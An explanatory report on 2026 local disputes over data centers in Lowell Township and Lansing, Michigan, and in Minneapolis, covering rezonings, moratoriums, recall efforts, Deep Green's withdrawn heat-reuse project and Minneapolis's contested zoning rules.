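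A township has less control over data centers once its ordinance allows them. Google won zoning approval in October for a 282-acre campus in Van Buren Township, near Detroit's airport, despite strong opposition from residents. Smotrich-Barr (2026) explains in *Google wins zoning approval for huge data center near Detroit airport* that local zoning boards have to approve any project that meets the rules. In a rezoning, by contrast, the board decides what the rules should be. Lowell's board therefore has the most control before it changes the zoning, and it has to put most of what it wants from Microsoft in the ordinance or in the conditions of the rezoning.

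State lawmakers could impose the pause that Lowell's board rejected. By June 2026, the House and Senate each had a three-bill package that would halt data center projects throughout Michigan, for one year in the Senate's version. The House package dated from February. FOX 17 reported that both packages were still in committee, and the legislature does not appear to have passed either since. Separate Senate bills would set stricter requirements for data centers without stopping them.

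### The recall petitions

A group called Lowell Township Recall filed seven petitions after the May vote, three against Hale and two each against Anderson and Thompson. It accused them of ignoring residents and putting Microsoft's interests first, according to FOX 17's *Lowell Township recall effort heads to Kent County courthouse* (2026). The group may have filed more than one petition per official in case the county rejected some of the wording. It did not target Blough or Vander Ziel, although the online petition had singled out both and called for the removal of all five who voted no.

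In Michigan, a county election commission first decides whether the stated reasons for a recall are clear and factual, not whether they are good reasons. The Kent County commission unanimously approved all seven petitions on June 16, according to FOX 17. The officials then had ten days to appeal, after which volunteers could start collecting signatures. A recall needs signatures equal to a quarter of the township's votes in the last election for governor. The group hoped to have enough by July 31, the deadline for the November ballot.

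It missed that ballot. Figueroa Nogueira (2026), in *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*, reported in August that at least 28 officials in eight Michigan communities had faced recall efforts over data centers. Only one of them, Elaine Ferris of the Mason City Council, was due to appear on the November ballot. The other efforts failed to qualify because of problems with signatures or petition language. Several of them show how loosely a recall can be connected to a data center vote:

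- In Mason, Ferris faced a recall over a vote for data center rules that she said were meant to protect the city. Residents also wanted to remove the mayor, but the county clerk rejected those petitions, according to Bouffard (2026), in *Recall effort continues against city of Mason mayor*.
- In Lyon Township, which had approved Project Flex, residents tried to recall all seven board members. The petitions cited a pay raise for township employees and did not mention the data center, according to ClickOnDetroit's *Residents fight back* (2026). By August, the organizers were considering the May 2027 ballot.
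- In Saline Township, Supervisor Tom Hammond and others survived a recall attempt over the settlement. Hammond told Bridge Michigan that he did not take it personally, even though some messages accused officials of taking bribes.
- In Augusta Township, near Ypsilanti, residents began collecting signatures against the whole board after it approved a rezoning for a $1 billion data center. They also forced a referendum on the rezoning itself, which Planet Detroit (2026) listed for August 4.

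The referendum in Augusta was a more direct remedy than a recall, which can remove the people who approved a rezoning but leaves the rezoning in force unless a new board or a court undoes it. If Lowell's board approves Microsoft's request, residents could petition for a referendum too.

Ferris told Bridge Michigan that local officials have "zero power to prevent this". That overstates their powerlessness, at least for a township where the developer needs a rezoning. But Sarah Mills, who teaches planning at the University of Michigan, pointed out that residents usually get involved after a developer has designed a project and applied, when it is hard to change much. She suggested that officials get commitments on jobs and taxes in writing. She also worried that recalls would cost communities their experienced officials and discourage others from serving.

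The effort in Lowell continued after August. On November 10, three residents filed to run against township board members in 2027, citing the data center and a wish for more transparency (Meyer, 2026, *3 Lowell neighbors file to challenge township board incumbents in 2027 election*). Michigan townships normally elect their boards in presidential election years, next in 2028, so the filings suggest a recall election in 2027, in which officials would run against challengers. The number of challengers also matches the number of officials named in the recall petitions, though it is unclear whether those petitions have formally qualified.

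### The draft ordinance of November 16

The township's advisory committee presented its proposed ordinance to the board on November 16. The nearly 30-page proposal sets requirements that developers would have to meet before a data center project could move forward, according to Meyer (2026) in *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments*.

The board received the draft almost exactly six months after it rejected the moratorium. A six-month pause beginning in May would have been about to expire, and the township would have needed to extend it to finish the work. But the committee produced the draft without a pause, and Microsoft had not won its rezoning in the meantime, so during those six months the moratorium's defeat did less harm than its supporters had feared. The defeat did mean that the planning commission spent a summer of meetings on an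 application for which it had no data center rules.

The most important part of the ordinance for Microsoft will be how it classifies data centers in the Light Industrial district, where the company asked for them to be a permitted use. If the township makes them a special use instead, it would still have to approve any project that met its written standards, so vague standards would give it little basis for rejecting one.

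The township can probably apply the new rules to Microsoft even though the company filed its application first. Michigan courts generally protect a developer's right to build under old zoning only after the developer has obtained a permit and started substantial construction, and Microsoft has done neither. The company could still sue if it thought the township had written the ordinance to make its project impossible.

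A draft from an advisory committee has no legal force. The township can add it to the zoning ordinance only after the planning commission holds a public hearing and sends the board a recommendation. No vote to adopt it had been reported by early December 2026.

Microsoft's rezoning request also appears to be undecided. In November, Baxtel still listed the campus as a planned project, with local zoning approval as the remaining obstacle and a 2029 target for the first phase. If the board takes up either measure after a successful recall in 2027, three of the five members who voted against the moratorium may no longer be in office.

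## Lansing, Michigan: a withdrawn project followed by a moratorium

The city council of Lansing, Michigan's capital, passed a six-month moratorium on data centers on July 13, 2026, when there was no known proposal for one in the city. The British company Deep Green had withdrawn its plan for a downtown data center on April 6, hours before the council was due to vote on it. The project had met strong opposition, even though it would have been far smaller than Microsoft's campus in Lowell Township and would have given its waste heat to the city's utility.

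### Deep Green's plan

Deep Green proposed a $120 million, two-story data center on city-owned parking lots between Cedar and Larch streets, in the district around the minor league baseball stadium. It would have been the company's sixth and largest data center and its first in the United States, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Proposed downtown data center focused on sustainability*. The building would have covered less than an acre. Deep Green would have paid $1.4 million for the land, which had sat undeveloped for 35 years, according to WKAR's *Lansing planners leave door open for controversial data center*.

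The company planned to rent space to several customers. Luke Gavin, its vice president for North America, said typical ones were universities, engineering firms and film-effects companies, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Deep Green data center*. Some might run specialized AI, for example to search for new drugs. CEO Mark Lee told the council in February that the center would not be used for generative AI. The city would have struggled to check that promise because the computers would have belonged to other companies.

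### How the heat reuse would have worked

Computers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and most data centers use additional electricity or evaporate water to remove it. In Lansing, a closed loop of water and glycol, an antifreeze, would have carried the heat away from the servers. Deep Green would have delivered the heat to a connection point on its site, and the Lansing Board of Water and Light (BWL), the city-owned utility, would have used it to warm the water it pumps to downtown buildings.

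The BWL was already replacing its century-old steam system with hot water, which can use heat at much lower temperatures. General Manager Dick Peffley said the free heat would cut the natural gas the utility burns for heating by 25 percent and save hot-water customers $1.1 million a year, according to WKAR's *BWL in talks for 20-year contract* (2026). Deep Green looks for city sites close to a heating network because heat is expensive to move over long distances.

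In January 2026 Deep Green and the BWL disclosed that the project would include an on-site power plant made up of fuel cells, which make electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. The plant would supply 16 MW of the 24 MW the data center needed, and the grid would supply the rest, according to Lansing City Pulse's *More details emerge about proposed downtown data center*. Deep Green would pay for the plant and the BWL would own it. Most of the donated heat would come from the natural gas used in the fuel cells, not from the servers.

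The fuel cells weakened the project's environmental case. Douglas Jester, an energy consultant and former BWL commissioner, said they emit far less sulfur, nitrogen oxides and soot than burning gas does, but still 60 to 70 percent of the carbon dioxide, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Trudging the depths on Deep Green proposal*. The BWL had estimated in November that the donated heat would cut emissions as much as taking 3,000 cars off the road. An anonymous opponent's blog post, Rhinoceros' *Is the Council Being Set Up to Vote on Deep Green Blind?* (2026), cites a Lansing State Journal estimate that the fuel cells would produce the same emissions as 11,109 cars. If both numbers are right, reusing the heat would have offset about a quarter of the fuel cells' emissions. Grid power would have caused emissions too, so not all of the fuel cells' emissions would have been additional.

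### 24 MW or 32 MW

The project that reached the council was 24 MW, the figure used in the November 2025 announcement, the city's hearings and nearly all the news coverage. The 32 MW figure comes from Lansing City Pulse's *After Data Center Withdrawal in Lansing, Activists Balance Celebration with Vigilance*, published after the project was withdrawn, and it matches no known version of the plan. The reporter may have added the 8 MW from the grid to a total that already included it.

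An earlier version of the project was smaller. Data Center Map's *Deep Green Lansing (DG06)*, a commercial directory entry, describes a 20 MW data center at the former Cooley Law School campus. City officials told Deep Green that a site in the middle of downtown would not get approved, and the company worked with them to find the parking lots.

### The planning commission's first vote

Peffley said in January that the BWL had been working with Deep Green for about nine months. Residents learned of the project around November 5, 2025, when the planning commission took up the rezoning. People filled the conference room and the hallway. Arianna Brown told the commission that it didn't have enough information to approve anything, and Matthew Stone worried about utility bills. James Blair, a former city council member, said the city had bought the land to put "something spectacular" at the entrance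 to downtown, according to WKAR's *Lansing delays vote on downtown data center planned within city limits* (2025). The commission put off its vote until December 2.

Other public bodies became more cautious in the meantime. The BWL's board dropped a proposal to let Peffley give final approval to data center contracts. An Ingham County environmental commission asked the BWL to publish plans showing that data centers would not raise electricity costs or undermine the state's clean energy goals, according to Lansing City Pulse's *Ingham County environmental commission calls for data center transparency*. The commission's chair, Chris Trubac, thought the project might be "incredibly beneficial" or harmful, depending on answers he did not yet have. The commission also noted that the BWL has fewer customers than a large utility to share the cost of a mistake.

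On December 2 the planning commission voted 4-3 against recommending the rezoning, then minutes later backed the sale of the land. The two votes made little sense together, because the site's "downtown core" zoning did not allow a data center and Deep Green had no other use for the land. Both votes were only advice to the council. Jack Pressman, Deep Green's development manager, called the vote on the sale "an excellent signal".

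### Promises and contracts

Deep Green's publicity also caused problems. The company quoted Doug Bessette, a Michigan State University researcher who studies public support for energy projects, but left out his remark that "a data center will never be sustainable". Bessette objected in writing, and people at a company webinar in January asked about the quotation. According to WKAR, Gavin replied that data centers could be sustainable if built the right way, and that this was why the company had focused on part of the quotation.

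Nearly 200 people came to the council meeting on February 9. About 90 spoke, most of them against the project, according to WKAR's *Proposed Lansing data center draws hundreds to meeting to express disapproval* (2026). Council members complained that Deep Green's promises were not binding. Deyanira Nevarez Martinez also said the company had asked for the rezoning too early, because the city still owned the land.

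Four days later Deep Green resubmitted the rezoning request together with the city and agreed to put several promises in contracts. It would pay for all the energy infrastructure up front, pay the published rates for energy and water, obey downtown noise limits and match the look of the neighborhood. It also committed to pay the city $1 million a year through the BWL and to use no more water than a small restaurant, about 500,000 gallons a year. The contracts did not include its promise of 15 permanent jobs.

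The zoning conditions also omitted heat reuse, the most distinctive part of the plan. Sue Stachowiak, the city's zoning administrator, said in January that the conditions limited the land to a data center but did not require heat reuse or require Deep Green to operate it. The conditions that Rhinoceros lists from the March version cover noise, architecture and a tax exemption, but not heat. If Deep Green had sold the building, the next owner could have run an ordinary data center there under the zoning.

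The planning commission reversed itself on March 3 and voted 5-2 for the rezoning. Three members who had voted no in December voted yes. One of them, John Ruge, said he had reconsidered what else was on the block and how "environmentally friendly" the project was compared with other data centers, according to WKAR's *Lansing Planning Commission recommends approving data center in reversal* (2026). Katie Alexander still voted no, saying she would probably object to any industrial use in the downtown core, so promises about noise or water were unlikely to persuade her.

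### What the city stood to gain

Supporters expected the project to bring the city nearly $2 million a year. About $1 million of that would come through the BWL, which gives the city a share of its revenue. Rhinoceros traces the $1 million to a data center running at 24 MW around the clock and paying 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.8 million a year, of which the city would receive 6 percent. The arithmetic is right, but in January the BWL had not yet set a price for the electricity from the fuel cells.

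The other half, from property tax, was less certain. According to Rhinoceros, the regional development agency's estimate of $933,081 a year covered every government that taxes the land, and the city's own share was $274,344. A downtown development authority would have taken that share to pay for the convention center and the stadium, among other things. The blog is hostile to the project, but Michigan does split property tax among many governments. If Rhinoceros is right about the rest, the project was worth closer to $1 million than $2 million a year to the city budget.

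### The withdrawal on April 6

Lee emailed the mayor and council on the afternoon of April 6 to withdraw the application. He gave no reason, according to WKAR's *Proposed data center won't move forward in Lansing as Deep Green withdraws* (2026). The council had planned to vote on the land sale and the rezoning that evening.

At least three of the eight council members opposed the project, according to Lansing City Pulse's *No data center in Lansing after Deep Green withdraws plans*. Three votes could not have defeated the project unless one of the measures needed more than a simple majority, and nobody has published a full count. The timing of the withdrawal suggests, but does not prove, that Deep Green expected to lose.

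Two of the opponents publicly explained their positions. Ryan Kost had promised to vote no after listening to constituents. He worried that the city could not hold Deep Green "legally accountable" for its promises, and that environmental standards weaker than Europe's would start "a race to the bottom". Nevarez Martinez said after the withdrawal that she would have voted no. She objected to putting a 16 MW gas-powered plant in a dense area near homes and businesses, which she called a basic planning question.

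About 100 people had signed up to speak that night, and many of those who spoke were celebrating. Jerry Norris, who runs a community center called The Fledge, was more guarded. He called the withdrawal a "block shot", not a win, and asked how the city had come so close to approving something so many people did not want.

Mayor Andy Schor had published a letter supporting the project five days earlier. He said he had been encouraged by the new revenue but had heard residents' concerns, and he invited people who had suggested housing for the parking lots to bring him proposals and financing, according to FOX 47 News' *Deep Green withdraws Lansing data center application* (2026). Norris called this "a deflection, not an invitation". But officials said the data center had been the only active proposal for the site, and a mixed-use project announced there in 2008 had collapsed in the recession.

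The Lansing Regional Chamber of Commerce called the withdrawal "deeply disappointing". Its president, Tim Daman, said the city could not expect better services while turning away the investments that make them possible. He also said Deep Green had addressed "every concern" through written responses and legally binding commitments. That was an overstatement, since Lee had told the council in February that the company had done no environmental study of the site. Rhinoceros also reported that when Kost asked for a community benefits agreement, a contract that would let residents enforce the company's promises, the company said such agreements were for developers seeking concessions from a city.

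The BWL still believed in the project but took the loss calmly. Peffley had said in January that if the council refused, there would be "no hard feelings" and the utility would move on to its next customer.

### Why the council wanted a pause anyway

Kost put a draft moratorium on the council's agenda about two weeks after the withdrawal. He said residents' objections to Deep Green had given the city "a great jumping off point" for writing rules, according to FOX 47 News' *Lansing considers data center moratorium after downtown plans pulled amid neighbor pushback*. Activists were also asking for a pause because they expected more proposals.

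Nevarez Martinez also wanted to close a gap in the council's control over data centers. The council had been able to stop Deep Green because the city owned the land and the land needed rezoning, but a company that bought a private industrial parcel might not have needed the council to approve a sale or a rezoning. Under the rules she was drafting, she said, "You can't just buy an industrial parcel and put a data center there," according to FOX 47 News' *Lansing moves toward temporary data center moratorium*.

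The draft then moved slowly. The council's development and planning committee advanced it on June 15, and a week later the council scheduled a public hearing for July 13. A developer could have applied during those three months, but none is known to have.

Daman objected at each step. He said a moratorium amounted to a closed sign and that Lansing might never know which opportunities it had missed, FOX 47 News reported. The BWL, which had promoted Deep Green's project for months, said only that it follows the city's direction.

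### The 7-1 vote

The council passed the moratorium on July 13, after the hearing. Jason Brown of UA Local 333, a plumbers and pipefitters union, said it made the city seem "unwilling to hear any new ideas". Brad Clark, a resident, accepted that the city needed time to write rules but warned against using the pause to keep data centers out, Michigan Public reported.

Kost answered that Lansing was doing what other communities around it had done. Mason had indeed paused in January and East Lansing in March, according to WKAR's *East Lansing passes data center moratorium while evaluating zoning ordinances* (2026), and Clinton County, just north of the city, had adopted a 12-month pause by late April. A developer would therefore have had to look farther from Lansing to avoid a moratorium.

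Nichole Keway Biber, an organizer with the environmental group Clean Water Action, wanted rules that included money set aside for demolition, a ban on new fossil fuel emissions and an end to non-disclosure agreements. If those drove a company away, she said, "then good." Council Vice President Trini Pehlivanoglu said the city could not promise to stay free of data centers forever, but she wanted a definition of them and preferred not to "build the plane while I'm flying it".

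Jeremy Garza cast the only no vote. He said the moratorium sent the wrong message and asked why the council was singling out data centers when factories also make noise and use water. "Golf courses use more water than data centers," he added, according to 1320 WILS's *Lansing City Council Approves Data Center Moratorium*. That is almost certainly true of Deep Green's 500,000 gallons a year, though not of every data center. However, the city already had zoning categories for factories but none for data centers.

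### What the moratorium covers and when it ends

The moratorium keeps the council from considering new data center proposals. The official summary by the City of Lansing (2026) calls it a temporary moratorium on "new Data Centers" and mentions no minimum size, so it appears to cover projects of any size. The moratorium would not affect the two data centers that the web hosting company Liquid Web has run in the area since 1997.

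The council passed the moratorium by ordinance rather than by resolution, which is the safer course in Michigan. However, it put the moratorium in Chapter 878 of the city code, outside the zoning chapters, which are numbered in the 1200s. That placement could invite the procedural challenge that Bommarito describes.

Sources differ by a day on when the moratorium began. Michigan Public gives July 27, but the city clerk's notice, which is the better authority, gives July 28. That date also fits the reported end date of January 25, 2027, which is the last day of a 182-day moratorium if July 28 counts as the first.

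### The draft rules

Nevarez Martinez's first draft would prohibit data centers in commercial and downtown commercial districts and require case-by-case review in industrial ones. In June she described data centers as a separate category of land use that would "always be conditional". Like Lowell Township, Lansing would need specific written standards to refuse a project, but the public descriptions of her draft include no limits on noise, water or on-site power plants.

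No later draft or vote had been reported by early December 2026, about seven weeks before the moratorium expires. Lansing may well need an extension, as East Lansing did. East Lansing started in March, set up a working group from several city departments and extended its pause to March 17, 2027. When its officials previewed limits on noise, building size and water use in October, they did not expect a final draft before December, according to East Lansing Info's *New Data Center Regulations Previewed at Community Meeting*.

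Developers are still interested in the area. *Data center plans unclear after Delhi Township meeting goes against proposal* (Ellis, 2026) reports that Lighthouse Sustainability met opposition in October to a proposed data center in nearby Delhi Township, where Lansing's moratorium does not apply.

### What was different about a small downtown project

Deep Green's building would have used far less water and power than a rural campus. It would have used 500,000 gallons of water a year, or about 1,400 a day, compared with a preliminary estimate of 30,000 a day for the Lowell campus. The Saline Township campus is to draw 1,400 MW, nearly 60 times as much power as Deep Green's building. Yet Lansing residents also talked about water and electric bills. Bessette thought Deep Green "got caught up in the growing opposition to data centers" and that the debate had lost much of its nuance, according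 to WKAR's *What Deep Green's failed Lansing proposal says* (2026). He also blamed the changes in the site and the power supply, which made the company look secretive even if it wasn't.

The downtown site raised objections that a campus on farmland would not, so lack of nuance is only part of the explanation. Alexander and Nevarez Martinez objected because they thought a power plant and an industrial building were a poor use of central land near homes, not because they confused the project with a hyperscale center. Liquid Web's data centers have attracted little attention in almost 30 years, but they are in plain buildings well outside downtown.

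The city also had unusual power over the project because it owned both the land and the utility. It could demand a payment, set the terms for electricity and refuse to sell, none of which Lowell Township can do with Microsoft. But this ownership also gave residents a reason to distrust the officials reviewing the project, since the city expected to earn money from it.

Heat reuse makes the choice of location harder. A data center can donate heat only if customers are nearby, and a campus surrounded by fields has few. Nevarez Martinez's rules would keep data centers out of the downtown districts where the BWL's heating customers are. That would protect the neighborhood from another power plant, but it could also rule out the kind of project Bessette said he would prefer if data centers had to be built. The city could allow one downtown on condition that it reuse its heat and generate no power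 on site, although Deep Green's plan would not have met those conditions.

The BWL is continuing to build its hot-water system without Deep Green, but spokesperson Amy Adamy told Lansing City Pulse that the utility would have to reassess the design and cost.

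## Minneapolis: from the April debate to an expired pause and a veto

Minneapolis paused most new data centers on May 21, 2026. The pause expired six months later with no permanent rules to replace it, because Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed the ordinance the city council had passed and the council could not override him. Much of the dispute was about downtown, where supporters of data centers wanted to put them in office buildings that had lost tenants and much of their value. Lansing's dispute was also largely about downtown, but over vacant parking lots.

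### The debate of April 23

On April 9, council members Aurin Chowdhury and Jason Chavez first raised the idea of a moratorium, according to *Minnesota Moratoria*, which found no specific project that prompted it. They wanted to halt new and expanded data centers citywide for one year.

On April 23 they moved to postpone the moratorium's introduction until May 21 rather than ask for a vote on the moratorium itself. According to FOX 9's *Minneapolis City Council grapples with future of data centers*, Chowdhury said she had meant to wait until the state legislative session ended and then introduce a text written with city staff. Lawmakers were also discussing data centers that session, and one bill would have paused new ones across Minnesota, which might have made a city moratorium unnecessary.

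Elizabeth Shaffer moved to send the proposal back to its authors. She called a blanket moratorium "a blunt tool" and worried that even discussing one could deter companies thinking of buying downtown buildings for data centers. Robin Wonsley said the city had other ways to raise revenue and did not have to let corporations "suck up all of our natural resources".

Shaffer's motion failed, and the postponement passed 8-5. Council member Jamison Whiting's *4.23.26 Scorecard* (2026), which explains his votes, lists Shaffer's motion as unsuccessful with eight ayes and five nays, but those counts must be reversed. Whiting was "highly skeptical" of a blanket moratorium but voted to postpone because he thought the council should see a complete text before ending the debate. So after April 23 Minneapolis had no pause, and the council had not decided whether to adopt one.

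### The Sleep Number building

Much of the opposition to a pause was based on one real estate deal. The Sleep Number building, a downtown office building with a data center for AI and cloud companies, sold earlier in the year for $235 million. That was more than eight times its assessed value, while most downtown buildings were selling at deep discounts, according to Daily Planet DC's *Minneapolis City Council approves six-month moratorium on large data centers* (2026).

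Whiting's *5.21.26 Scorecard* (2026) explains why such a sale matters to homeowners. Each year the city sets its total property tax, called the levy, and divides it among properties by value. Homeowners pay a larger share when downtown offices lose value, and downtown values had fallen for five straight years through 2025. Shaffer said the Sleep Number building's higher value meant $2 million in city taxes instead of $250,000. With a fixed levy, the difference would lower other owners' bills by a combined $1.75 million without giving the city more to spend.

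One sale is weak evidence of what other buildings would be worth. Adam Duininck, who runs the Minneapolis Downtown Council, a business group, said the Sleep Number building was originally meant to house a data center, around 1980. Data centers need high ceilings and floors that can hold heavy equipment, he said in an interview for MPR News' *Minneapolis Downtown Council welcomes exemption for downtown in data center moratorium*. He added that his group would not support putting them in "all kinds of vacant spaces".

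Duininck had in mind data centers on a floor or two of some of the larger towers, or in the basement of the Dayton's Project, a former department store, so that the owners could find new uses for the rest. The tax argument therefore applies to only a handful of buildings. It could still be a good argument, but data centers in those buildings would not restore the value of downtown as a whole.

### A moratorium that began before its hearing

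Chowdhury held a town hall about a week before the May vote. About two dozen people came, and the discussion focused on hyperscale data centers, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis data center moratorium*. Minneapolis is densely built and has little room for a hyperscale campus, but people had come to use "hyperscale" to refer to data centers in general.

Introducing an ordinance normally has no immediate effect. According to the City of Minneapolis' *Zoning code amendment process*, a council member gives notice at one meeting and explains the proposed change at the next, and the council then refers it to staff for analysis. Whiting wrote that such votes usually pass unanimously. In Minneapolis, however, a zoning moratorium takes effect on introduction, before the public hearing and the final vote. Without that rule, developers could avoid the pause by filing applications in the weeks between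 introduction and passage.

The city had used the same method in 2023 to pause scrapyards, commercial laundries and several other industrial uses. That ordinance, Ellison's *Moratorium on Certain High Impact Industrial Uses* (2023), set a six-month pause starting the day it was introduced. City departments could not grant any zoning approval, building permit or license for those uses, though an owner could ask the council for a hardship waiver. The pause would end early if new industrial rules took effect. The data center moratorium was to be the next chapter of the city code and probably worked similarly.

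Minnesota's interim ordinance statute does not require a hearing before most pauses, so the timing alone was not a problem. But the statute lets a city "adopt" an interim ordinance. A developer who could not get a permit between the May introduction and the final vote in June might have argued that the city had not yet adopted one, though no developer is known to have done so.

### Six months instead of twelve

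Because the pause would take effect immediately, its sponsors needed a majority on May 21. Council Vice President Jamal Osman proposed an amendment that shortened the pause from a year to six months and exempted most downtown data centers. Chowdhury accepted it, and the council voted 8-5 to introduce the moratorium.

Whiting voted yes and was glad to have a compromise that could pass the first time. Aisha Chughtai also supported it, calling it "meaningful progress", but she thought it shortsighted to treat data centers as the solution to downtown vacancies. Council President Elliott Payne called the six-month pause "a practical move" while the city worked on permanent rules.

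Shaffer thought six months was better than a year but said the vote still sent the message that Minneapolis was "closed for business", according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council imposes six-month halt on data centers*. Michael Rainville also voted no because he wanted investors to have confidence in the city. The Minneapolis Building and Construction Trades Council saw no need for a moratorium but acknowledged that the council had tried to "minimize unintended harms".

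State law would have allowed a one-year pause, lasting until May 2027. The shorter six-month term mattered because the city had to finish its study, draft the rules, hold hearings and pass an ordinance by November 21, with no time for a second attempt if the first one failed.

### What the exemption covered

The pause exempted only data centers that were downtown and had less than 350,000 square feet of new or expanded space. Downtown meant the area between Interstate 35W, Interstate 94, Plymouth Avenue and the Mississippi River.

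Some accounts omit that the pause also covered data centers of 350,000 square feet or less outside downtown. Broadband Breakfast's *Minneapolis Approves Six Month Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026) describes a measure that applied to data centers larger than 350,000 square feet and let smaller ones go ahead downtown. The Daily Planet DC article has the same gap in its opening, although it states the exemption correctly further down. Whiting's one-line summary of his own vote mentions only a moratorium on centers over 350,000 square feet. If the pause had covered only those, a developer could have proposed a 300,000-square-foot data center in any neighborhood where the zoning allowed it.

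The size limit was generous enough to exempt a building the size of those planned for Project Flex, the hyperscale campus in Lyon Township, Michigan, which would average no more than 300,000 square feet each. Duininck said the downtown projects he supported would use about 10 or 20 MW, somewhat less than Deep Green's in Lansing, but the exemption did not hold developers to that. A limit based on floor space did not invite the argument made in the lawsuit against Eagan, though, that a city was regulating electricity.

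### The June hearing and the final vote

The council's Business, Housing and Zoning Committee heard more than an hour of public comment at its June 16 hearing, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis data center pause heads back to City Council*. Marya Hart of the Sierra Club warned that poorly regulated data centers could pollute water, drain aquifers and raise electric bills. Jake Pettit of the pipefitters' union Local 539 said data centers provided thousands of hours of work for its members. Most of the union representatives opposed the pause. Chowdhury said the city's zoning categories dated from an older generation of telecommunications equipment and did not adequately address today's data centers. The committee backed the moratorium 5-1.

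The full council gave final approval on June 25 in a 7-5 vote. "This is not a ban on data centers, y'all," Chowdhury said. She called it a five-month moratorium because the first month had already passed, which is why some headlines, such as Audacy's *Minneapolis City Council has imposed a 5-month data center moratorium*, give the shorter length.

Chavez represents the Phillips neighborhood, which already has a lot of pollution, and he suspected a strategy to bring more data centers to places like it. The final measure partly satisfied both him and Shaffer. Shaffer could still hope for investment in downtown buildings, and Phillips was outside the exempt area.

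Duininck would have preferred an ordinary change to the zoning code. He argued that the city could study data centers and write rules without stopping anyone in the meantime. The council had voted 13-0 on May 21 to order the study separately, so even opponents of a pause wanted the research. But a study alone would not have kept a developer from applying under the old categories before the new rules were ready.

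Duininck said the Downtown Council took eight City Council members through the Sleep Number building in two or three weeks to make its case. He also suggested that data centers close to users would speed up AI services, whose answers can take minutes. That argument is weak because sending data a few hundred miles takes a small fraction of a second, and long waits come mostly from the computing.

### Why the mayor could veto only the later ordinance

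In May the council had only introduced an ordinance, so there was no finished law for Frey to sign or veto. MPR News reported that the interim ordinance did not need his signature, and the moratorium went into effect without it. It is less clear whether he could have vetoed the version the council passed in June. If he could, seven supporters would not have been enough to override a veto.

The council could start a temporary halt with a simple majority of its 13 members. The permanent rules had to go through the full process for amending the zoning code, pass the council, and then go to Mayor Frey. If he vetoed them, the council would need at least nine votes to override him, two more than a simple majority.

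### The study and the first draft

The study order required staff to compare how cities in the region and across the country regulate data centers, particularly in urban areas, and to examine their effects on tax revenue, the environment and the energy grid. The city has published the resulting report. According to the City of Minneapolis, the new zoning rules are meant to define data centers, cap their size, restrict them to certain districts and reduce their noise. Developers would also have to report how much energy and water they plan to use.

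Servers that support only the property they are on would usually not count as a data center, so a hospital or bank could keep its own server room. This avoids the problem Bommarito found in moratoriums that don't define "data center."

Staff published a first draft in August. It would have allowed data centers throughout downtown and let property owners in many other commercial areas apply for a data center overlay district, which adds special rules to a property's ordinary zoning. *Stopping Data Centers in Minneapolis* (Minneapolis City Council, 2026), a council member's newsletter, listed Dinkytown, Cedar Riverside, East Lake Street and West Broadway among the eligible places. It also reported that the city soon took the draft down and replaced it with much vaguer language.

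The newsletter opposes data centers anywhere in Minneapolis and blames corporate lobbyists for the "loopholes" in the moratorium. But its account of the draft is probably right, since a summary of a city meeting by Govly, a site for government contractors, also mentions overlay districts for smaller data centers outside downtown. According to that summary, downtown data centers would be a conditional use, with a limit on "white space", the floor area for computing equipment. Developers would also have to coordinate with utilities and reduce noise.

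A 60-day comment period began in August, and the planning commission scheduled a hearing for October 13. By the time the council took up the rules in November, staff were proposing to allow new data centers only downtown, with no more than 175,000 square feet of server space each. The moratorium's limit was twice as high but counted all new or expanded space, so the two are not directly comparable.

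Downtown residents also had objections. A developer wanted to buy the former Minnesota Star Tribune printing plant, next to apartment buildings in the North Loop, but backed out after a public backlash. The North Loop is part of downtown, so the moratorium would not have stopped the project if it was under 350,000 square feet.

### What the state building code prevents

People told the City of Minneapolis they were worried about energy, water and noise. The city warns that it cannot address some issues "in the way people might expect", because Minnesota's building code controls building components and systems, and cities can't make their own rules for them.

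Water use is probably the clearest example, because it depends largely on a data center's cooling equipment, which is part of the building's systems. Champaign County's draft would require closed-loop cooling, but a Minnesota city that required it would probably be intruding on the state code. A rule requiring more efficient electrical equipment would raise the same problem.

Zoning still lets the city decide where data centers can go, how large they can be and how much noise they can make. The city can also ask for information, which is presumably why the rules would require data centers to report their planned energy and water use instead of limiting it. Reporting would not save water or electricity, but it would give officials a power figure before they decided on a project. Lowell Township still lacked that figure when it reviewed Microsoft's plans in June.

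The size cap limits electricity use only loosely because, like the floor-area threshold in Champaign County, it does not stop a developer from packing powerful AI equipment into a small space.

### The November compromise

The city received about 1,600 written comments. Most opposed data centers, and nearly half wanted a complete ban, according to the analysis in MPR News' *Data center regulations up for vote at Minneapolis City Council* (2026). The comments show how little organized support data centers had outside business groups and unions, though people who write to a city council are not a representative sample. The Minnesota AFL-CIO and the building trades council wanted looser rules, including permission to build outside downtown and a higher size cap or no cap.

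Four versions of the rules were in play by mid-November:

- **City staff:** data centers only downtown, with up to 175,000 square feet of server space.
- **The planning commission:** a strict limit of 50,000 square feet and a council vote on each new data center.
- **The council committee, November 9:** up to 150,000 square feet, only in existing downtown buildings that also have other uses. Any center with more than 50,000 square feet of server space would have to buy into a renewable energy program. The council would not vote on each project.
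- **The full council, November 12:** the committee's compromise, with a council vote on each project added.

The committee's version passed unanimously, with Whiting absent. At the same meeting, progressive members tried to add a full ban or a council vote on each project, but failed on a 6-6 vote. Soren Stevenson said downtown needed people, not "more computers". Shaffer, a lead writer of the rules, said there were no cranes on the skyline and construction workers needed jobs. She conceded that data centers do not create many permanent jobs, but said they create more than vacant space does.

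Frey had said in August that a data center should not be the only use of a building, and the committee's version reflected that view. So on November 9 the city had rules that every member present had supported and that the mayor might well have signed.

### The 7-6 vote

Several dozen opponents of data centers rallied outside City Hall the next day. On November 12 the council added the requirement for its own approval of every new data center, then passed the ordinance 7-6, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council votes to require case-by-case approval of new data centers* (2026). The members voted as follows:

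- **Yes:** Chavez, Chowdhury, Chughtai, Payne, Stevenson, Whiting and Wonsley.
- **No:** Osman, Linea Palmisano, Rainville, Shaffer, LaTrisha Vetaw and Pearll Warren.

Whiting had missed the tied vote three days earlier, so he most likely broke the tie on the amendment. Members who wanted to ban data centers voted for an ordinance that allowed them, and Shaffer voted against rules she had helped to write.

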